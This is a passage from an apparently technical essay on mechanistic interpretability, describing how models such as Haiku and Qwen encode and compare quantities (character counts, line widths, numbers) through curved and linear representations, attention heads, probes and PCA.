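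A matrix can also slide a straight line along itself, since one matrix turns (s, 1) into (s + ε, 1) for every s. Dorrell and colleagues rule out the two-dimensional version of this code because its activity grows without limit. A matrix can slide the parabola along itself too, if the parabola has a constant entry. Only sines and cosines meet all three requirements in this table.

| Code | One matrix shifts every value by ε | Dot product can peak at a match | Length stays bounded as the range grows |
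|---|---|---|---|
| Line (s, 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Parabola (s, s², 1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sines and cosines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arbitrary curve on a sphere | Generally no | Yes, without an offset | Yes |

Packing many values into few dimensions isn't enough to explain a curve that a head can shift. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the curves in their simulation of attracting and repelling points ripple, but generally no matrix can shift them along themselves. Such a matrix does exist for their other construction, which starts from a ring of 150 vectors and keeps the leading waves. Moving every vector to the next place on the ring leaves the table of similarities unchanged, so the shift preserves the space that the leading waves span and still works after the reduction to a few dimensions. Haiku's curve may be so close to this construction partly because the model needs to compare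 counts at an offset, though Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether this need shaped the curve during training.

### Haiku's boundary heads

Gurnee and colleagues found the heads that make this comparison by tracing which features influenced one another on the "aluminum" prompt, where the count is 42 and lines have at most 50 characters. Some of the influence on the newline prediction came from earlier newlines. The largest key-side contribution came from a feature that responded to previous lines of 40 to 60 characters, and the largest query-side contribution came from one that responded to counts of 35 to 50. They call a head that links two such features a boundary head.

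They had already trained a probe for each character count, and now trained another 150 for line width. To see how a boundary head relates the two quantities, they multiplied the count probes by its query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix, then measured the cosines between the results. Gurnee and colleagues report three comparisons:

| Where they compared the probes | Best-matching width for a count | Highest cosine |
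|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The same number | About 0.25 |
| After the boundary head's matrices | A slightly larger number | About 1 |
| After a random head's matrices, same layer | Almost no pattern | – |

The low cosine in the residual stream means the count and the width lie mostly in different dimensions there. The boundary head's matrices map the two curves into a shared space and shift one along the other. The random head doesn't do this, so passing through a head isn't enough to align two curves. The cosines also ring, as they do within the count curve, but the softmax makes the resulting weaker matches negligible.

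The alignment holds across the range of widths, so the head can detect the end of a line without a separate mechanism for each width. The head also works with separators other than a single newline, such as double newlines or vertical bars. The query and key matrices determine only where the head attends, and separate weights determine what it copies from there, including the type of separator.

The shift is probably not the same number of characters at every count. Haiku's count features widen as the count grows, so a step of one character covers less of the curve at high counts. If it covered half as much at 120 as at 30, a pure rotation that added 8 characters at 30 would add about 16 at 120. A head's matrices can do more than rotate, which might correct some of this variation. Gurnee and colleagues summarize each head by its average offset, which doesn't show how much the offset varies.

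### Several heads, one estimate

A single boundary head gives an ambiguous answer. In the worked example, the score was 0.93 with either 13 or 3 characters remaining, because these values lie on either side of the peak. The head's output doesn't distinguish them either. If only the newline's share of what the head copies changes, the output moves back and forth along one line, so equal attention produces equal outputs.

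Gurnee and colleagues found this problem in Haiku. The head they number 0 gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so a model with only that head couldn't distinguish a nearly full line from one with room for several more words. If the head's response were symmetric, it would peak at 11. A second head that peaked at 5 would separate the two cases, since it would respond much more strongly to 5 than to 17.

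Haiku has several such heads, each with a different offset. They usually come in sets of about three, and more than one layer has a set. In one example, the first head aligns each count with the same width, the second with a larger width, and the third with a smaller one. The third head's response would peak only after the line had passed its limit, which seldom happens in wrapped text, so the response should keep rising as the line fills up.

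The researchers then measured each head's output on text with fewer than 40 characters remaining. The outputs of three heads in one layer changed most over different ranges:

| Head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output lay close to a single line, but the three lines pointed in different directions. Their sum traced a two-dimensional curve on which the values were evenly spaced. Haiku compares positions on two curves and gets a position on a third, which represents the characters remaining. Each sparse feature along this curve responds at a certain distance from the end of the line of text. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

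Two interventions show that Haiku uses the result. Removing the two-dimensional subspace raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum prompt, eight characters are left on the line, but the word and its full stop need ten, including the space before them. Replacing the average activation for eight characters remaining with the average for another number changed the probability of a newline.

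These interventions change the comparison's output but not the rotation itself. The evidence for the rotation is that the heads' weights align the two curves at an offset, and that the heads respond on real text as the weights predict. The researchers also report that after finding the first boundary head, they correctly predicted there would be others, because a single head couldn't produce a curved output. A stricter test would be to edit a head's matrices to change its offset, then check whether Haiku breaks lines earlier or later by the expected number of characters.

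Haiku's explicit judgments of length seem to depend on the same count. Inserting "@@", the code delimiter that disrupted line-breaking, also misled the model when it had to say which of two pieces of text was shorter. If the text after the "@@" was longer than the alternative, Haiku chose the alternative, as it would if the count restarted at the "@@". The experiment doesn't show whether the boundary heads make these explicit comparisons too.

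### Near is easier than greater

Matching curves works well for testing whether two quantities are equal, differ by a certain amount, or lie within k of each other. It works less well for testing which is greater, because that answer should stay the same however far apart the quantities are, while a matching score falls off on both sides of its peak.

A head can partly determine which of two quantities is larger by rotating a circle a quarter turn. The score then becomes sin ω(s − t), which is positive when s is slightly greater than t and negative when it is slightly less. But the sign reverses once the difference exceeds half a turn. On the circle with 180 positions, a count of 140 against a width of 30 gives sin 220°, or −0.64, which wrongly indicates that 140 is smaller. To get the sign right for every pair from 1 to 150, the circle needs about 300 positions, which leaves less distance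 between neighbouring values. Even then, the score is greatest at a quarter turn and shrinks for larger differences.

With both quantities at the same token and readable along straight directions, the comparison is much simpler. Yang and colleagues give a construction in which an MLP subtracts one number from the other and applies a threshold. For whole numbers, it can compute

ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(s − t − 1)

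where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 whenever s is greater than t and 0 otherwise, over any range. Haiku's last step is a question of this kind, whether the next word is longer than the space remaining, and by then a flat boundary separates most of the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't.

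## Comparing quantities along straight directions

If two quantities sit at the same token and lie along different directions, a single dot product can subtract one from the other. Call the quantities y₁ and y₂ and their directions v₁ and v₂. If the same rising function f sets the position along each direction, the activation contains

x = f(y₁)·v₁ + f(y₂)·v₂

Each pair of values is then a point on a plane. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The dot product of x with v₁ − v₂ is f(y₁) − f(y₂), which is positive if y₁ is larger and negative if y₂ is larger. The points where y₁ = y₂ form a straight line across the plane, so which value is larger depends only on which side of that line x is on. With f(y) = y, the pair (60, 10) gives 50 and the pair (10, 60) gives −50.

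The two directions have to differ, because otherwise both of these pairs would add up to 70·v₁ and the order would be lost. Directions that nearly coincide preserve the order but make the result sensitive to noise. If c is the cosine between them, the vector whose dot product with the activation gives f(y₁) − f(y₂) is (v₁ − v₂)/(1 − c). Its length, √(2/(1 − c)), multiplies any noise in the activation, and is 1.4 for perpendicular directions and 4.5 for a cosine of 0.9.

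Compression and normalization interfere less with comparison than with tasks that need the exact value. Any increasing f preserves the order, though a logarithmic one puts 98 and 99 about nine times closer together than 10 and 11. Normalization divides the difference between the encoded values by a positive number, which preserves its sign as long as the rest of the activation adds nothing along v₁ − v₂. But if y₁ and y₂ were encoded by different functions, the points where they are equal would form a curve, which a straight boundary could only approximate.

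### How Qwen picks the larger number

Hindupur and colleagues found this arrangement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompt gave one solved example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", then asked for the maximum of two new numbers. They recorded activations for 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders. Qwen gives the right answer for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

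They used patching to find out which parts of the activations matter. For example, they ran Qwen on the pair (99, 61), then on (12, 61), and copied part of an activation from the first run into the second. Without this swap, Qwen answers 61 on the second prompt. A successful swap changes the answer to 12, not 99. The copied part therefore encodes which position holds the larger number, and Qwen takes the number itself from the prompt. The score for a swap, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of 400 held-out examples in which Qwen answers with the second prompt's number at the position that held the larger number in the first.

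In layer 13, the activations at the first number's position trace a curve visible in the first and third principal components. But the top principal component had little effect on the answer, so Hindupur and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping the activation's component along it changes the output as intended. The component along the resulting direction, u, rises with the number, and swapping it alone succeeded in 94% of cases.

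Qwen then brings the two numbers together at the second number's position. Head 14 in layer 14 attends from there to the first number, whatever its value, and copies it over along a new direction, v₁. The second number already lies along v₂, the top principal component at that position. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is only −0.08, whereas u and v₂ are much more closely aligned, so moving the first number from u to v₁ reduces interference between the two numbers.

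A straight line in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. Hindupur and colleagues moved activations around this plane by setting the two coordinates to their averages for chosen numbers from 15 to 95. The contours of equal probability for Qwen's answer ran roughly parallel to the line, as expected if the answer depends on the difference between the coordinates.

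The table gives the score for each swap, depending on which number differed between the two prompts.

| Swapped part | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 0.940 | – |
| v₁, in the output of head 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| v₂, in layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| v₁ and v₂, as two separate swaps | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| The whole plane | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| The whole activation in layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |
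| Answer direction in layer 15 | 1.000 | 0.655 |

Swapping the plane works almost as well as swapping the entire layer-14 activation. However, the two coordinates aren't as separate as they are in the formula. When only the first number differs, swapping v₂ alone has no effect, but swapping it along with v₁ raises the score from 0.460 to 0.675. If v₂ held only the second number, which is the same in both prompts, adding it to the swap wouldn't raise the score. So v₂ probably also carries some information about the first number, or about which number is larger, but too little to change the answer by itself.

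### Locally tuned neurons on a magnitude plane

Qwen compares the two numbers in two stages, although a single dot product with v₁ − v₂ would be enough. Hindupur and colleagues ranked the 37,888 MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 by their estimated effect on the answer when the plane is swapped. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both when the first number differed and when the second did. Holding these twelve at their original values made swapping the plane much less effective.

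The layer-14 neurons respond to limited ranges of the two numbers. Some identify a region of the plane, such as pairs of numbers that are close together, while others compare the numbers only within part of the range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results to distinguish the two possible answers over the whole range. Several of them write to a single direction in the residual stream, whose value indicates which number is larger.

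Qwen's type of neuron can produce a local response from straight inputs because it multiplies two dot products, one of which first passes through a gate that suppresses negative values. Let d = f(y₁) − f(y₂), and suppose one dot product gives c + d and the other c − d, for some constant c well above zero. While the gate is open, the neuron's output is about

(c + d)(c − d) = c² − d²

This peaks when the numbers are equal and falls to zero when d reaches c. The gate keeps the output near zero when d is below −c, and the output turns negative when d is above c.

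Qwen's comparison therefore mixes the two codes. The numbers arrive as magnitudes, and locally tuned neurons read them. Similarly, in Verguts and Fias's model of number perception, steadily rising units feed tuned ones. But Qwen's neurons are tuned to regions of number pairs, whereas the units in a place code for one quantity are tuned to values of that quantity. It isn't clear why Qwen needs the local stage when a straight line already separates the answers. The two numbers may follow slightly different functions, which would bend the exact boundary and let several local comparisons fit it better than one line could.

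### Three numbers

With three numbers, a single flat boundary can no longer separate the cases where the third is the largest. The third number must exceed both of the others, so these cases fill a wedge between two planes, and the model needs a nonlinear step to identify them.

Hindupur and colleagues found, using 1,500 triples, that Qwen extends the same method to three numbers. Heads 14 and 18 of layer 14 copy the first two magnitudes to the third number's position, where Qwen adds them to the third magnitude, each along its own direction. MLP neurons then compute a yes-or-no flag for whether the third number is the largest so far. Qwen computes a similar flag at the second number's position. For 35, 80 and 52, the flag is on at 80 and off at 52. At the last token of the prompt, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the maximum. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that Qwen works backwards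 to the last number whose flag is on, but they haven't established how the head does this.

The causal evidence is weaker for three numbers than for two. When the first or second of the three numbers differed, swaps at the third number's position almost never changed the answer. The researchers instead measured how far each swap moved the model's scores for the candidate answers. Changes to the second number had particularly little effect on these scores, which suggests that Qwen computes whether that number is the largest partly at other positions.

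### Comparing remembered facts

Models also have to compare quantities that aren't written in the prompt. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", with 5,000 each about birth year, death year and latitude. They used only people and places for which the model could state the value correctly. With the best wording, it answered about 75% of the birth and death questions correctly, but only 56% of the latitude questions; guessing would get 50%.

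The researchers located each property with partial least squares, as Heinzerling and Inui had done for single facts. Five components predicted each property with an R² above 0.8. They then shifted the activation at the end of the second name along the first component, leaving the first name's activations unchanged. For births and deaths, this changed many more answers than a shift in a random direction. For latitude, the difference was much smaller, even though a probe could predict latitude well. A probe can therefore predict a quantity from a model's activations even when the model can't compare that quantity reliably.

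This is evidence that the direction affects comparisons, but it doesn't show that the model compares magnitudes in order. El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, including any that changed the wrong way. A stricter test would check whether moving the second birth year later makes the model more likely to answer that the first person was born earlier.

They repeated the birth-year experiment on Mistral 7B and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in the study of written numbers. In Qwen, the shifts abruptly stopped changing answers at about layer 16. This fits the other study, in which Qwen compares written numbers in layers 14 and 15. Changing a quantity after the comparison should have no effect. But even with the best wording, Qwen answered only 58% of the birth-year questions correctly, so it may have done little comparing.

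### Whether the next word fits

Haiku uses a similar comparison in the last step of line-breaking to determine whether the next word fits in the space remaining. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model and averaged them for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

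Gurnee and colleagues then added each average for characters remaining to each average for token length. A plane separated the sums in which the token fits from those in which it is too long. In the aluminum prompt, 8 characters remain and 10 are needed, so the difference is −2, which is on the side of the plane where Haiku should break the line.

Sums of averages lack the variation among individual tokens, so real text is a harder test. On real text, the same plane achieved an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the line should break gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it shouldn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors occur because the classifier uses only three dimensions, and others because Haiku doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

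Haiku also has features that are active only near this boundary. Break predictors are active only if the next token would overrun the line, and break suppressors only if it would barely fit. The model seems to test only the word it expects, not every possible word. If it tested them all, it would give the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit, and the rest of its prediction would be much the same as in unwrapped text. Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions with and without line breaks and found that they differed too much for the model to be testing every word.

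### How far the Qwen result reaches

The account of Qwen covers one operation in one model, and it depends partly on directions that an optimizer chose for their effect on the answer. Such a search can find directions that change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use, and it can overfit. When Hindupur and colleagues fitted a direction to 16 examples, it scored 1.000 on those and 0.688 on new ones, so they used 128 examples instead. A second run from a different starting point then found almost the same u, with a cosine of 0.99.

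Swapping the whole layer-13 activation at the first number gave the intended answer in only 7% of cases, compared with 94% for swapping u alone, even though the full swap includes the change along u. This is still a reason for caution, because something in the rest of the activation must counteract the change or lead Qwen to a different answer. The copying head and the twelve neurons make a pure shortcut less likely, as does the choice of v₂. The researchers used an ordinary principal component for v₂ because an optimized direction at that position partly encoded the result of the comparison.

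The swaps show that these directions are sufficient to change the answer. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the directions are necessary, since Qwen might solve the task another way without them. Some evidence of necessity comes from a different model, Qwen3-32B. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) erased the direction that encodes rank from every layer while the model compared the populations of US states, and its direct answers became less accurate.

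Erasing the direction did not reduce accuracy when Qwen3 reasoned step by step about orderings given in the prompt. Russin and colleagues found that in 15 of 18 language models, accuracy on familiar orderings was higher for items further apart in the ordering, while accuracy on new orderings was lower. Noisy positions along a line would produce the pattern for familiar orderings, because distant points are easier to tell apart. With new orderings, comparing a more distant pair takes more steps of reasoning, each of which can go wrong.

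Other model families may also compare written numbers differently. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" In the four Qwen models, one or two attention heads had an unusually large effect, and their outputs separated "yes" cases from "no" cases along one direction. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the two cases were already separable before the most influential heads, and no small group of heads stood out.

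Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen heads create this signal, because they found no separation in the residual stream just before those heads. But a head can copy information from other tokens. In the experiments on maxima, the answer was present at the second number's position by layer 15, and the most influential head in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 18. That head may only be copying the answer to the end of the prompt.

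### Do close numbers need finer structure?

The two-digit swaps in the Qwen study used widely spaced numbers, so the leading digits always differed. A direction that tracked only the tens digit would therefore give the same answers as one that tracked the full value. Qwen also correctly compares all 810 ordered pairs that share a leading digit, but the swaps did not include any of these pairs.

The plane may be too coarse to separate numbers as close as 57 and 58. Hindupur and colleagues report that the first number accounts for 87% of the variance in the v₁ coordinate. If the other 13% were all noise and the numbers were evenly spaced, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 10 units. With the same noise in v₂, comparisons based on the plane alone would order 57 and 58 correctly only 53% of the time, and numbers 10 apart only 76% of the time. Since Qwen makes no errors, either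 much of that 13% is harmless variation, such as an influence from the second number, or Qwen also uses information from outside the plane.

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found a similar limit in seven open-weight models, using pairs in mixed notation such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number, then compared the two predictions. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the predictions was no better than guessing. A probe trained to predict which number was larger did better in general, and much better in four of the models. The activations therefore contain more precise information about which number is larger than the two predicted magnitudes provide.

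The models themselves answered only 50% to 70% of these mixed-notation questions correctly. Yuchi and colleagues found that models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. A probe might be noisier than the model's own way of reading magnitude, but the models could also be comparing digits.

The errors of Llama 3 8B are evidence that it represents numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked it to compare numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. It got 6% of pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model compared positions on a noisy line, it would make many more errors on numbers a few units apart than on numbers hundreds apart.

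Levy and Geva also found that Llama represents each digit on its own circle. Probes reading these circles recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time, while a single circular probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. A digit has only ten values, so each circle can tolerate more noise than a line with hundreds of values. To compare numbers this way, a model would have to prioritize the leading digit and use later digits only to break ties. It is not known whether Qwen does this for 57 and 58, but swaps between numbers with the same leading digit could help answer the question.

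Measurement units provide another case where one magnitude per quantity seems too simple. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model could convert both to metres and compare the results. On a logarithmic scale, the conversion is just addition:

log 110 + log 0.01 − log 1.2 − log 1 ≈ −0.04

The result is negative, so 1.2 m is longer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on such questions and found that accuracy dropped sharply as this margin approached zero.

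For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the exact margin explained only 2% of the variance in Qwen3-4B's preference between the two answers. Two cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. So the model seems to combine these two orderings more than it compares converted lengths. Sasaki and colleagues also controlled the answer better by swapping the differences in number and unit than by swapping the two converted lengths. But they used 512 dimensions for each difference, so these swaps aren't evidence that either lies along a single line.

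### Ordering and matching

Straight directions work well for ordering, because the difference between two magnitudes keeps its sign however far apart they are. Matching at an offset requires a dot product that peaks at that offset. Straight directions can't produce this peak, because a dot product on the magnitude plane only rises, only falls or stays constant along any straight path. Haiku's boundary heads use curves to produce it.

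| | Ordering | Matching at an offset |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is y₁ larger than y₂? | Is s about ε below t? |
| Score | f(y₁) − f(y₂) | Query·key, highest when t = s + ε |
| Far from the boundary or match | Keeps its sign | Falls away, with some ringing |
| Where the quantities are | At the same token | At different tokens |
| Examples | Qwen's maximum, Haiku's check that a word fits | Haiku's boundary heads |

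Qwen's head 14 attends to the first number regardless of its value, so the head only moves the number, and the MLPs make the comparison. In Haiku's boundary heads, by contrast, the attention score is itself the comparison.

The task doesn't fully determine the code, though. Whether fewer than 8 characters are left is also an ordering question, and Haiku could in principle copy the line width to the current token and subtract the count. Over 150 counts, this would require a long and finely divided line. For a range of about 15 characters, a short, coarsely divided line is enough, and Haiku switches from matching curves to using a flat boundary.

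## What probes reveal and conceal about the code

Gurnee and colleagues report that a linear regression predicts Haiku's character count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, even though the average activations for the 150 counts lie on a curve that takes up six dimensions. As in the ten-value example, a linear probe needs only one direction along which the curve keeps rising, so the high R² is weaker evidence for a magnitude direction than it looks.

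### A good linear fit to a bent path

The closed six-dimensional curve used earlier to compare precision shows how well a probe can do without any straight line. Let the angle θ run from −180° to 180° as the count goes from 1 to 150. The curve's coordinates are the sines and cosines of θ, 2θ and 3θ, and a linear probe can only add these up with fixed weights. In radians, the angle equals an endless sum of sines:

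θ = 2 · (sin θ − (sin 2θ)/2 + (sin 3θ)/3 − …)

The probe can reproduce the first three terms exactly. The cosines don't help, because they are the same for θ and −θ. The kth term accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance in θ, so R² is 0.61 with one frequency, 0.76 with two and 0.83 with three. Most of the remaining error occurs near the join, where 150 is next to 1. The probe's output is about 130 for a count of 140 and about 78 for a count of 150.

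Opening the curve removes the join, and the score rises sharply.

| Curve | Dimensions | R² of the best linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Closed circle | 2 | 0.61 |
| Closed, three frequencies | 6 | 0.83 |
| Half circle | 2 | 0.986 |
| Three frequencies, 150 of 180 positions used | 6 | 0.99 |

These curves have no noise and no straight sections. A half circle would give almost exactly Haiku's score, with a typical error of 5 characters caused entirely by the bend. The probe would estimate a count of 107 as 113 and a count of 150 as 136.

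A single R² doesn't distinguish this kind of error from random scatter around a straight line. Plotting the probe's average error at each count would help, because that average stays close to zero for an evenly spaced line but swings between positive and negative for the half circle. A straight line with uneven spacing, such as logarithmic spacing, would also produce swings, so the plot can rule out an evenly spaced line but can't show that the representation is curved.

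Gurnee and colleagues' unsuccessful early probes blended separate quantities and used one-dimensional regression, which assumes that a quantity is represented along a straight line. The researchers also didn't expect to find line width only at the newlines. High scores do little to rule out such mistakes, because a probe for the wrong quantity can still score well if that quantity is correlated with the right one.

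### Tests that separate the codes

Several other measurements give different results for the two codes, at least in the ideal case.

| Test | Magnitude direction | Place code |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no probe for each value | Fails for middle values | Works across the range |
| Components of the averages | One | Several |
| Tuning curves | Rise or fall throughout | Peak at different values |
| Probe trained on half the range | Works on the other half | Goes badly wrong |
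| Patching one direction | As good as patching the subspace | Less effective |

**One classifier per value.** On a straight line, a linear probe for the count 42 can't score highest at 42, for the same reason that an attention head can't match two magnitude directions. A classifier that chooses among all 150 values can get around this with a squared term, as the parabola did for attention. If it gives value i the score

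i·s − i²/2

then i = s always wins, even though every score is a straight line in s. Gurnee and colleagues used a 150-way classifier, so its accuracy alone doesn't rule out a magnitude direction. The probes' weights are more informative. On a line, all 150 weight vectors could be multiples of one direction, but in Haiku the first six components of the weight vectors captured only 82% of their variance. Each probe's response also peaked near its own count, which a line doesn't allow.

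Averages can hide differences between tokens that share a value. Bassi and Tomar caution that the averages can lie close to a straight line even if the tokens at each value form several separate clusters. This may be true of Haiku, because some of its count features respond differently on wide and narrow lines of text. A count of 30 may therefore correspond to different points in different documents, with the average somewhere between them. Plotting individual tokens in the same subspace would show whether this happens.

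**Tuning curves.** Chen and Verguts showed with simulated neurons that noise can make units whose responses rise steadily look tuned when researchers sort them by the quantity that produces their largest response. To guard against this, researchers can find each feature's peak on half the data and plot its curve on the other half.

**Held-out ranges.** Suppose we train a probe on counts 1 to 75 from the half circle. It fits them well, but beyond 75 its predictions climb to just under 90, then fall to about 74 at a count of 150. If the counts lay on an evenly spaced line, a probe trained on the same range would extrapolate correctly. Holding out a block in the middle of the range is a weaker test, because the probe can interpolate from both sides. Gurnee and Tegmark's test with missing centuries was mostly of this kind.

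Researchers can also hold out a type of input instead of a range. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B to predict the logarithm of a number written either as a decimal or in scientific notation. A probe trained on both forms reached an R² above 0.998, but probes trained on one form and tested on the other scored only 0.56 and 0.34. The mixed probe found a direction that works for both notations, but many directions fit a single notation equally well, and most of them depend on details of that notation. A probe trained and tested on numbers in scientific papers, which can be dates, measurements or citation numbers, reached only 0.51.

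A probe can score near 1 and still miss small differences between numbers. The mixed probe's median error was about 2.3%, which is small for a range covering several powers of ten but too large to distinguish 570 from 575. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that linear probes couldn't reconstruct the original number exactly, and raises the possibility that the encoding is only approximately linear, as a floating-point format would be.

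**Shuffled controls.** Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers among their examples and found that their regressions could no longer predict them, which shows that the original regressions weren't just fitting noise. That control doesn't distinguish a line from a curve. A more informative test gives each count a new random label, the same one every time it occurs, and fits a probe to the averages for the 150 counts. If each count had its own perpendicular direction, the probe could fit any labelling perfectly. A six-dimensional curve would give an R² of about 0.04 on average, and a line about 0.007. The test can therefore detect a separate direction for each value, but it hardly distinguishes a line from a low-dimensional curve.

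**Patching.** Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another:

new activation = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", setting the count at "also" six characters lower so that the two counts were consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter the line break. A more informative test would apply the same patch along the regression's direction alone. If that worked as well as the six-dimensional patch, the model could be reading the count along that single direction.

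A failed one-dimensional patch would be harder to interpret. Regression weights are fit to predict the count as accurately as possible, so they tilt away from noisy directions. They may not match the direction in which activations move when the count changes, or the direction that later layers use. Researchers would have to try several ways of choosing the direction before concluding that the model needs the whole curve.

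### Curves that appear in any smooth data

A striking curve in the principal components can mislead as easily as a high R². When data change smoothly over time or space, their principal components tend to be waves, even if nothing in the data oscillates, and plotting one wave against another produces loops and arcs. Shinn (2023) described this problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses it and illustrates the wider problem of interpreting principal components with three datasets, including a line drawing of a dinosaur, that all have the same components.

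*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example of how this happens. Suppose every neuron in a population has the same bell-shaped response z(t) over time, multiplied by its own constant aᵢ. One component describes all of them. Now shift each neuron's response by a small amount τᵢ. To a first approximation, its response becomes

aᵢ·z(t) + aᵢ·τᵢ·z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bell. PCA finds a second component that goes up and then down, although each neuron still has a single bump. Larger shifts add further wiggles. The features in a place code are also bumps shifted along a range, so PCA will show waves here too. The waves correctly describe the path of the activations, but they don't mean that the model keeps a separate oscillating signal for each component.

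Even a random path can look orderly. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that for a long random walk in many dimensions, the principal components are cosine waves and the kth one holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance. Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

By that formula, three components hold 83% of a random walk's variance and six hold 91%. In Haiku, six components hold 95%, which isn't much more. The curves in most of the open models are more concentrated, with 94% to 98% of the variance in three components, but GPT-2's share is 79%, less than a random walk's. So a high share of variance in a few components, or a helix in a three-dimensional plot, adds little to the observation that neighbouring counts have similar activations.

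The evidence for Haiku's curve goes beyond its appearance. Removing the subspace makes the model worse at predicting newlines, and the boundary heads' weights align the count with the line width. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies the same standard to PCA plots of how transformers change during training. Turning points in such plots can be artefacts, so the paper treats one trend as meaningful only because a separate measure, the loss on unfamiliar data, shows it too.

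### Information present and information used

Qwen's number representations do form a curve, but the model compares numbers along straight directions. A linear probe can likewise find information that the model fails to use. To measure this gap, Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activation at the end of each mixed-notation question and compared its answers with the models' own. They also fine-tuned each model on the task, once in the ordinary way and once with an added reward for making the classifier accurate.

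| Model | Classifier | Model's answer | After fine-tuning | With classifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
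| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Llama 2 had one of the best classifier scores but answered barely better than chance. Both Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever the values were. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the information may become available too late in the network to affect the answer. Classifiers became accurate only in later layers. The models with the best probe scores in the first three layers also tended to answer best, but this is a correlation across only seven models.

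Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap. The models saw a solved example before each question, and Llama 2 and Mistral seem to have imitated it superficially. The classifiers worked on questions without an example. The classifier may also do part of the comparison itself. If the final activation contains both magnitudes along different directions, a linear classifier can subtract one from the other, whether or not the model does. Yuchi and colleagues think four of the models do make the comparison internally, because the classifiers remained accurate for numbers too close for the other probes to separate.

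The fine-tuning results are some evidence that the models use the representations that probes find, but they are not conclusive. Adding the classifier reward raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, though accuracy fell slightly in Llama-3.1. Since the reward depends on which number is larger, it also gives the model extra training on the right answer. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that "probing reveals representation, not usage" and that they didn't edit the representations while the models were answering.

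### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders can find a quantity that probes miss, but they break its curve into many features, each of which can look like something else.

Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text. Reading the passages that activated them most strongly didn't reveal how the features differed. The differences became clear only on synthetic text in which the researchers controlled the count and the line width.

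One family of features responds at the start of a line according to how much room was left on the line before it. This helps predict the next word, because if a line ended with nine characters to spare, the word that follows was probably too long to fit. An automatic labelling system that works from example passages could easily call every member a "newline feature", which would be true but would leave out the amount of room left. Gurnee and colleagues call the wider problem of describing one curve as many interacting pieces a "complexity tax".

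#### Would larger dictionaries slice the curve more finely?

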